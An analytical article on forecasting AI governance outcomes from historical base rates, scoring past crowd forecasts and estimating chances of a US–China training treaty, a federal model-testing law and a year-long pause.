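The study compares a hand-compiled list of events from 2015 to 2025 with worldwide news coverage and Google search data. The burst coincided with the most enthusiastic AI coverage in the data, so alarming news was apparently not the main cause. Adding the amount of news coverage to search interest did not improve predictions of regulation. This is consistent with governments responding to public attention, but the tests were inconclusive. Attention, new capabilities and new laws may have been rising together.

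The two averages cannot settle the question either, because they would differ even without a sudden jump. If regulatory events had doubled smoothly about every 20 months from the start of 2015 to the end of 2025, the averages before and after ChatGPT's release would have been almost the same as those in the study. Some of the later events, such as the EU's adoption of the AI Act, also resulted from work that began before the release.

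Most technical breakthroughs don't have this effect. The study's author knew of no direct regulatory response to AlexNet in 2012 or to AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016. Banner finds no burst of securities rules after the invention of the telegraph or the telephone, though traders adopted both early. ChatGPT may have been different because millions of people could try it themselves.

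### Including shocks in a forecast

A forecaster can allow for shocks by considering two possible futures, one with a shock before the deadline and one without:

P(rule) = P(shock) × P(rule, if shock) + [1 − P(shock)] × P(rule, if no shock)

In an invented example, a legislature passed four laws on a subject over forty years, during which the country had five relevant shocks. Two of the laws passed within two years after a shock. The five two-year periods after shocks total ten years, so the rate in those years was 0.2 laws per year, compared with 0.067 in the other thirty.

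For a forecast covering the next four years, the chance of a law is 23% if no shock occurs. If one occurs early enough for the full two years of higher rates to fall before the deadline, the chance is 41%. With five shocks in forty years, about half of all four-year periods would contain one:

0.5 × 41% + 0.5 × 23% = 32%

The long-run average of 0.1 laws per year gives almost the same answer, 33%. That average already includes the effects of past shocks, so it can work well for a forecast made in advance. Separate forecasts for futures with and without a shock are more useful once a shock has happened, when the forecast should rise to 41%, or if shocks are likely to become more common. With a 90% chance of a shock, the forecast would be about 40%.

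The most likely mistake is to count shocks twice. A forecaster who used the 33% average for the future without a shock would get 37% overall, which is too high because the average already includes some laws passed in response to shocks.

The hardest number to estimate is how much a major shock raises the rate of government action. The study of natural hazards found no increase, while the count of AI regulatory events rose almost sevenfold, partly because of a trend that may have continued anyway. A cautious assumption is that a major shock multiplies the ordinary rate by two to four for about two years. The higher end applies to a narrow rule that a regulator can issue under existing powers, or a bill that is already close to passing. An outcome that was very unlikely before the shock will usually remain unlikely. If the ordinary rate is 1% a year, tripling it for two years gives about a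 6% chance.

The two drug laws took eight to eleven months from the first reports of harm, even with bills already in Congress. A disaster six months before a deadline would therefore probably come too late to produce a statute.

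## How have these rates been used to forecast AI policy?

Few published forecasts of AI policy start from a base rate. Most come from crowds or panels that recorded a probability but not the past cases behind it. Several essays argue from past cases without counting how often each outcome occurred. The clearest exception is a 2023 estimate of how long the United States and China would take to negotiate an AI agreement.

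### A forecast with stated reference classes

Oliver Guest, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, considered an agreement that would ban training runs likely to produce dangerous AI and enforce the ban with inspections. Guest took the average negotiating times of five groups of past agreements and weighted them by relevance.

| Reference class | Weight | Average years |
|---|---|---|
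| Nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements to cover a major category of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Richer countries' agreements on nuclear inspections | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest lowered it to about four years, with a 90% range of two to eight, mainly because governments that feared a catastrophe should negotiate faster.

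Without the inspection agreements, the average falls sharply, to 3.3 years. Those agreements are also measured differently, up to entry into force instead of signature. All five classes contain only agreements that governments concluded, so they provide no data on how often talks fail. Guest looked for data on the share of proposed agreements that governments make, found none, and relied on judgement. Guest estimated a 40% chance that serious talks would begin if the public and policymakers in both countries were already very worried about AI and advocates pushed hard for an agreement.

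*How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS*, a follow-up from the Bristol AI Safety Centre, used Guest's four-year figure and estimated a 60% chance that policymakers would become worried enough by 2026. It put the chance of reaching an agreement in time for it to be useful at 40% or more. The 2026 forecast is hard to score because neither author defined how much worry is enough.

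### The 2023 workshop

In 2023, the forecasting website Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop with about 20 professional forecasters and AI specialists. The organisers started from four imagined worlds in 2030 and asked what would lead to each. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the median answers, which come from only five or six people per question. The published summary gives no base rates.

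Five of the forecasts can now be scored fairly easily. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better.

| Question | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must report large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Yes, in 2023 | 0.72 |
| An open-source model matches GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Yes, in 2024 | 0.30 |
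| Both main candidates discuss AI meaningfully in a 2024 US presidential debate | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| The US president publicly opposes an AI race by 2025 | 8.5% | No | 0.01 |
| The Chinese president does so by 2025 | 5% | No | 0.00 |

The average is 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. But that result depends on how one question is resolved. In October 2023, five months after Aldred published the forecasts, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about training runs above a set size. Counting the order as a "yes" gives the 0.24. If the question required a statute, the answer is "no" and the average improves to 0.10.

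The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. As with the trading halts after the 2010 flash crash, the government could act quickly because it already had the power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the requirement lasted less than 15 months.

Another forecast gave a 50% chance that three of the largest AI companies would jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, which counts on a loose reading but probably not on a strict one, because those commitments apply only if a company finds a risk that it cannot control.

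The participants gave US limits on computing power a 10% chance by 2025, or 30% if a "moderate" AI catastrophe came first. That threefold increase is within the two- to fourfold range suggested earlier for a major shock. However, their definition of a moderate catastrophe covered any disaster that led a senior official from one of five major powers to express concern, and they gave such a disaster an 80% chance by 2030. Most such events would be far too small to triple the chance of a law.

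They also thought strict policies would tend to arrive together. They gave a 7% chance to a rule by 2027 against AI models calling themselves through software, and a 5% chance to both that rule and export controls on powerful models. This implies that if the US adopted the first rule, there would be about a 70% chance of it also adopting the export controls.

### The Metaculus treaty questions

The best-known crowd forecast of an AI treaty is Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024). Any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development" would count, including one that only monitored AI or a large treaty that both countries joined, but a joint statement would not. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points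 out that this was not a formal agreement. The 2025 part of the question resolved "no" on 1 January 2025.

A second version asks only whether both countries will have signed such a treaty.

| Version | Date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party to a treaty | October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Party to a treaty | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Party to a treaty | October 2025 | 16% | 25% | – |
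| Signed a treaty | December 2024 | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| Signed a treaty | October 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |

If the later parts set their deadlines the same way as the 2025 part, "by 2030" means before 1 January 2030, a year earlier than the end of 2030.

The figures for joining a treaty are about 60% of those for signing one. The forecasters therefore seem to expect that if both countries sign a treaty before 2030, both will probably have ratified it by then. That looks optimistic, since both signed the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996 and neither has ratified it. The comparison is rough because the forecasters were partly different for the two versions.

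In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance of a treaty by 2025. They scored 98.2 on that part of the question, on a scale where constant forecasts of 50% earn 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. The score is weak evidence of their skill, because the question had opened less than ten months before the deadline and almost anyone would have answered "no".

It is also unclear whether the forecasters used base rates, because Metaculus publishes a combined probability without the reasoning behind it. By October 2025, the question about joining a treaty had 22 forecasters and only three comments. The October 2024 figures imply a hazard rate of about 4.3% a year until 2030, 2.7% a year in the next five years and 2.1% a year in the five after that. The forecasters may have believed that a treaty was most likely in the late 2020s. Or they may have underestimated how quickly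 a small yearly chance adds up, a common mistake that Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Converting probabilities into yearly rates makes forecasts with different deadlines easier to compare. Reversing the formula from the first section gives

r = −ln(1 − P) ÷ t

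where ln is the natural logarithm. The table includes one play-money betting market, Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development by EOY 2033?*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

| Outcome | Source and date | Deadline | Probability | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China treaty on openness about large training runs | Aldred, May 2023 | 2030 | 16% | 2.6% |
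| US and China both party to an AI treaty | Metaculus, October 2025 | 2030 | 16% | 4.2% |
| US–China agreement to limit frontier AI | Metaculus, June 2026 | 2029 | 9% | 3.7% |
| Enforced international moratorium on frontier AGI development | Manifold, March 2026 | End of 2033 | 23% | 3.4% |
| US signs a treaty banning autonomous weapons | Metaculus, October 2025 | 2031 | 5% | 1.0% |

The first four rates are surprisingly close for such different outcomes. An enforced moratorium should be much harder to agree on than a treaty that only monitors AI, yet its rate is nearly as high. The Manifold market had only a handful of traders, so its figure deserves the least weight. The low forecast for autonomous weapons looks sensible so far, since the United States has opposed even a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

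Some individual forecasters explain their reasoning. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 15% chance that talks would produce a well-designed pause if the US government decided it wanted an AI pause and approached China. Alexander's main reason for hope is that China is behind and would benefit from a delay. The main reasons for doubt are China's reputation as a difficult negotiating partner and the Trump administration's ability to handle such talks. Alexander does not cite a base rate. About half of the American and Canadian trade negotiations in Konken's data succeeded, so 15% is far below that rate, a large discount for rivalry and the difficulty of the subject.

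By contrast, *US–China Track 1 AI dialogue commits* (April 2026) does use past frequency to forecast whether the two governments will issue a joint document on AI benchmarks by the end of 2027. Its starting point is that no such document exists and that the two countries have rarely agreed on shared standards.

AI systems now make forecasts too. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May 2026 they were approaching the accuracy of the Metaculus crowd but still well behind its professional forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that on another test, ForecastBench, the median member of the public fell from second place to 22nd in about a year as AI systems overtook them. These scores cover questions on many subjects, and a system that forecasts next month's elections well may not do well on a treaty ten years away.

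### Two readings of past bans

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that moratoria on technology tend to be either lifted quickly or turned into indefinite bans. His examples of the first kind include the pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research, and his examples of the second include the 1958 halt in nuclear testing and the bans on human cloning. He expected an AI pause to be extended by default, because nobody could prove that a new system was safe enough to end the pause. Germany's three-month suspension of nuclear plants in 2011, for example, became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett gave a 10–50% chance to legal restrictions with no fixed end date that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

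Barnett's two categories leave out moratoria that collapse or expire, which made up four of the nine completed cases in the earlier table. One of the four was the 1958 halt, after which the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before the treaty that Barnett treats as the halt's continuation. Barnett's examples also cannot be used to estimate how likely a pause is to begin, because they include only moratoria that did begin. No government has yet paused the development of advanced AI, so Barnett's prediction about extensions remains untested.

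Barnett thought a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state, because training an advanced model keeps getting cheaper. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger replies that ordinary regulation has often held back a technology while the rest of society carried on as normal. In 1973 US officials expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has stayed at about 20% since the late 1980s. Heninger argues that this happened because regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were no longer worth building. Progress also slowed abroad, which Heninger attributes to the difficulty of rebuilding a centre of innovation elsewhere.

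Heninger's cases suggest that existing institutions can hold back a technology for about 50 years. But in most of these cases regulation or opposition did hold the technology back, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Heninger acknowledges that most technologies face no such restrictions, and that successfully banning a frightening technology takes a concerted effort. AI research is also easier to move abroad than a nuclear industry, although regulators have an advantage because few companies make advanced chips.

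So far AI rules have not tightened steadily in the way Heninger describes. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, and Colorado greatly narrowed its AI act. But three years is a short test, given that the US created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission 33 years after the first reactor.

### Will politics respond in time?

*Regulatory lags for new technology 2013 notes* drew the opposite lesson from history, that AI could advance for five years or more without meaningful political control, "especially if it avoids any obvious mistakes". In one of its cases, several self-driving cars completed a US government desert race in 2005, but the first state law on them came in 2011 and left the hardest questions about liability open.

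If the prediction's five years began with GPT-3 in May 2020, they ended in May 2025. By then China had rules on generative AI, and the EU's first AI bans had taken effect. Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation* notes that China issued its rules on synthetic media on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. The prediction was therefore wrong if any binding rule counts as meaningful control, but closer to the truth if control means being able to stop developers from building more powerful models, which none of these rules was meant to do.

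One commenter objected that the examples in the notes, such as hacking and fast share trading, never threatened the political system, so governments had little reason to hurry. Governments might react faster to AI if they saw it as a threat to their own power.

Heninger's view and the view in the notes could both be right, because they describe different stages. Governments may take many years to respond to a technology and then regulate it so heavily that progress stops. Forecasts should give more weight to the first stage over the next four years and to the second over the next forty.

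### Does AI policy have a reference class?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised the most general objection to this kind of forecasting in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that nobody can use past frequencies to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because no past event is similar enough. They also argue that there is no reliable theory for calculating it, so the published estimates are guesses. In one tournament, a high estimate from the AI experts was at least 100 times a low estimate from the professional forecasters. They say governments should not impose costly policies based on numbers that nobody can justify to the public.

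Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of a reference class a matter of degree. Car insurers have excellent reference classes, and those for geopolitical events are fuzzier but still useful. They quote Philip Tetlock's example of Greece leaving the euro, which looked unique in 2015 but could count as a failed negotiation or as a state leaving an international agreement. Treaties, laws and pauses on AI are much closer to this example than to human extinction, because they would have to come from the same legislatures and foreign ministries that produced the past cases.

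The objection is stronger for a policy with few precedents, such as a verified limit on AI training that binds rival powers. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute commissioned a search for comparable cases, *How well will policymakers handle AGI*. Jonah Sinick, who did the research, judged the 2008 financial crisis similar enough to give a small reason for concern. He found smallpox eradication only somewhat comparable and rejected solar storms as a comparison because the risk they posed was far too small.

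Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't be used to tell whether a forecaster exaggerates the chance of very unlikely events. The same problem affects policy forecasts. Ruling out a 1% chance with 95% confidence would take about 300 similar questions in which the event never happened, and there have been far fewer questions about AI treaties. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1%, they may therefore never find out who was right.

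Forecasters who avoid base rates still have to rely on their own judgement, which is often no better. Tetlock and colleagues recall that experts in Tetlock's earlier research had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates on several subjects, including changes in policy. A base rate also partly meets the demand for justification, since anyone can check which cases it includes and argue for different ones.

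Expert knowledge can improve on a base rate. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think, so the study is only modest evidence that anyone can forecast an AI treaty decades ahead.

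## What do the rates imply for an AI treaty, law or pause?

As of December 2026, a treaty that limits frontier AI training has about a 3% chance of binding both the United States and China by the end of 2030. A federal law that requires outside testing of frontier models has about a 20% chance of passing by the end of 2028. If a binding pause on frontier training ever begins, it has about a 60% chance of lasting a year. Each figure combines measured rates from earlier sections with judgements, which are labelled in the workings below.

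### What people have proposed

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Other major developers supported the call, but policymakers' reactions were mixed, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

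In November, Amodei followed with an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits and independent evaluators inside companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, by requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

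On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers could easily game this measure.

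The strictest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

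Several groups have also published draft treaties or outlines. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most of these proposals would regulate any model whose training uses more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold difference. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of government AI safety institutes could pause development above a threshold if the risks were unacceptable.

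The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a complete agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would cover new models of that size. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and inspectors would check how developers used their AI chips. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

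### A US–China treaty by the end of 2030

For this forecast, a treaty is any agreement that is binding under international law and bans, caps or requires a licence for some frontier training runs. Executive agreements count, but political commitments and agreements only to monitor AI or share information do not. The treaty must be in force for both countries by 31 December 2030.

The first reference class is two-party negotiations. To finish in time, formal talks probably have to open by the end of 2027, which leaves two years to agree on a text and one year to bring it into force. Konken's trade data give a 30% chance of agreement within two years of the start. Of the eight nuclear arms treaties that Washington and Moscow signed from SALT I to New START, four took effect within a year of signing. No dataset shows how often rivals open talks of this kind, so the first input, 20%, is a judgement:

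0.20 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 3%

The second class is two-party treaties in which the United States and China limit their own weapons or other strategic technology. They have not concluded one since they established diplomatic relations in January 1979. After 48 years without one, the formula for events that have never happened gives a chance of 4 ÷ 52, or 8%, over the next four years. That is an upper limit for an AI treaty, partly because it includes treaties on any strategic technology.

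Recent steps by the US and China make talks more likely. In September the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. They also expect to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). However, neither side has explained how their understanding on military AI will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

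Other facts make agreement less likely. In September, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the November meeting. None of the announced talks is a negotiation about limiting training. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety but also to keep its export controls.

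The adjustments in the table are judgements. The new dialogue raises the chance of formal talks from 20% to 30%. Rivalry lowers the chance of agreement from 30% to 20%, because trade negotiations seldom put a country's security at risk.

| Input | Basis | Before present facts | After | Plausible range | Forecast across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal talks open by the end of 2027 | Judgement | 20% | 30% | 10–60% | 1–6% |
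| Agreed text within two years | Trade talks, then judgement | 30% | 20% | 10–40% | 1.5–6% |
| In force within another year | Eight nuclear arms treaties | 50% | 50% | 25–75% | 1.5–4.5% |
| All three | | 3% | 3% | | |

The two adjustments cancel out, so the forecast stays at 3%. The forecast depends most on the chance that talks open, but it would be only 10% even if talks were certain to open by the end of 2027. A treaty open to most countries would probably take longer, since only two of the eight sets of many-party talks produced a text within four years.

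A reasonable overall range is 1–8%. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance to a US–China agreement to limit frontier AI by 2029, which is above this range despite the earlier deadline. They may know something that the trade and arms control records don't show, or they may be underweighting the number of steps.

### A federal testing law by the end of 2028

This forecast resolves "yes" if a bill becomes law by 31 December 2028 and requires frontier developers to let an outside body evaluate their models or audit their safety measures. The requirement may take effect after that date. Executive orders and voluntary agreements don't count.

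Some proposals are borderline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) discusses a framework in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, must evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A statute like this would count because the evaluation is compulsory. If a forecasting question required the power to block a release, the forecast should be much lower.

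The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) explains in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the sponsors took the bill from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

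Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that by mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee, including one that would require outside audits, but none had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends must start again in the next one, which sits until January 2029.

The first reference class is the four Congresses since 2019. Based on their record, the next Congress has a 17% chance of setting safety rules for frontier developers. Perhaps 60% of such laws would require outside testing. That share is a judgement, and it is not higher because the state laws that federal legislators are using as models focus on publishing safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Multiplying the two gives a 10% chance that the next Congress will require outside testing.

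The second class is House bills. In the 117th Congress, 40% of those that passed the House became law, either on their own or inside another bill. The chances that a testing bill clears committee (60%) and then passes the House (50%) are both judgements:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 12%

The two classes give similar answers, though each depends on judgements that could easily be wrong by half.

Several facts make a law more likely. Amodei has asked for mandatory testing since June. The six companies in September's White House accord have already accepted outside audits, so a legal duty would change less for them. The administration is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But Trump is reluctant to add guardrails, and he will be president for the whole period. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating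 ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A bill that overrides state laws could also meet the resistance that defeated the 2025 attempt in the Senate.

These facts roughly cancel out (again a judgement), leaving about 11%. The main reason to go higher is the possibility of a shock. If there is a 50% chance of one early enough to triple the rate for the whole period, the earlier two-state calculation gives about 20%. ChatGPT was released during the past four Congresses, but there was no major AI disaster, so this adjustment probably double counts little.

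The forecast depends most on the White House's position. The bill's chance of becoming law after passing the House might be 10% if the president opposed it and 80% if he supported it. With the other inputs unchanged, the overall forecast would be 3% with his opposition and 24% with his support, or 6% and 40% after allowing for a shock. The 6–40% range is a fair measure of the forecast's uncertainty. A clear statement from the president for or against a testing law should change the forecast more than another company's endorsement.

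### A pause that lasts a year

In this forecast, a pause begins when a law, treaty or government order stops the leading developers in the United States or China from training models above a stated level. To count, it must stay in force for twelve months. Renewals count toward the twelve months, but an exemption that lets a leading developer resume training ends the pause. Voluntary pauses do not count, and neither does a standing rule such as Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait between models.

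Based on the well-known moratoria, a pause has about an 80% chance of lasting at least a year. Local pauses on data centres, the second reference class, are usually short, and perhaps 55% will last a full year. That figure is a judgement because most of them have not yet ended. Weighting the two classes equally, which is also a judgement, gives 68%.

An AI pause would come under more pressure than most of these cases. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, so the case for ending the pause would be strongest about halfway through the year. But a government would probably impose a pause only after a serious scare, and officials would find it hard to lift one while the public was still afraid. An adjusted figure of 60% seems reasonable, though this is also a judgement.

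A pause's chance of lasting a year depends mostly on its official term. If the pause has a term of at least a year, or no end date, the chance is about 85%, close to the 86% implied by the rate at which the well-known moratoria ended in their first five years, exp(−0.15). If the term is shorter, the chance is perhaps 35%, because the government would have to renew the pause. The 35% is a judgement. The bird flu pause and the current American halt in nuclear testing both outlasted initial terms of less than a year, but famous moratoria are a biased sample.

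If the two kinds of pause are equally likely, the result is 60%:

0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 35% = 60%

A forecaster who learns the official term should stop using the average and start from 85% or 35% instead.

### Would the rules arrive in time?

Amodei wrote in June that AI was advancing "at a lightning pace" while legislation moved very slowly, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has since shortened its timelines. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) says all its authors expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow development. Another group, Sentinel, expects superhuman AI in about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

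The next table shows when each kind of process would finish if it began in January 2027 and succeeded in a typical time.

| Process | Typical length | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| Order from a regulator with existing powers | 1–4 months | February to May 2027 |
| US law after a disaster, with a bill already in Congress | 8–11 months | September to December 2027 |
| Text of a two-party agreement | 18–30 months | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 |
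| EU technology law, from proposal to adoption | 3–4.5 years | 2030 to mid-2031 |
| Text of a many-party treaty | About 6 years | Early 2033 |

If the AI Futures Project is right, only the first two would be finished before the technology they were meant to govern arrived. A later agreement could still limit later systems, but this would be harder because, as Scher and colleagues note, better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation. A training limit that looks strict in 2027 could therefore be too loose by 2029.

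The opposing view is that high stakes make governments move faster. They adopted two treaties within five months of Chernobyl, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty took 45 days from the announcement of the Moscow talks. Some members of Congress show signs of the same urgency over AI. According to LawAI, Trahan agreed to work on the Great American AI Act because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. She and Obernolte then turned the central part of the draft into a bill in seven weeks. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject.

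In all these cases, much of the work had been done before the fast stage began. This is the best argument for writing draft treaties now, even if no government is ready to sign one. A draft cannot settle a dispute over verification like the one that held up the test ban for years, but it can save time once governments want an agreement.

High stakes can also slow an agreement down. The Chernobyl treaties required little of governments, while a limit on AI training would make each country give up a possible military and economic advantage. If leaders believe that the first country to build superhuman AI will dominate the others, they have an urgent reason to want a treaty, but they also have a reason to think it dangerous to stop first. Fear probably speeds up talks only when both sides are more worried about the technology than about each other.

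Faster negotiation alone would not change the treaty forecast much. In Konken's data, doubling the rate at which talks succeed would raise the chance of agreement within two years from 30% to about 50%. The same proportional increase would raise the adjusted forecast from 3% to 5%. Urgency would have a larger effect if it led the two governments to open formal talks.

The AI timelines may also be wrong. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited experts whose median dates for AI that automates AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. If the date is near 2033, there would be time for a typical two-party negotiation to fail once and start again.
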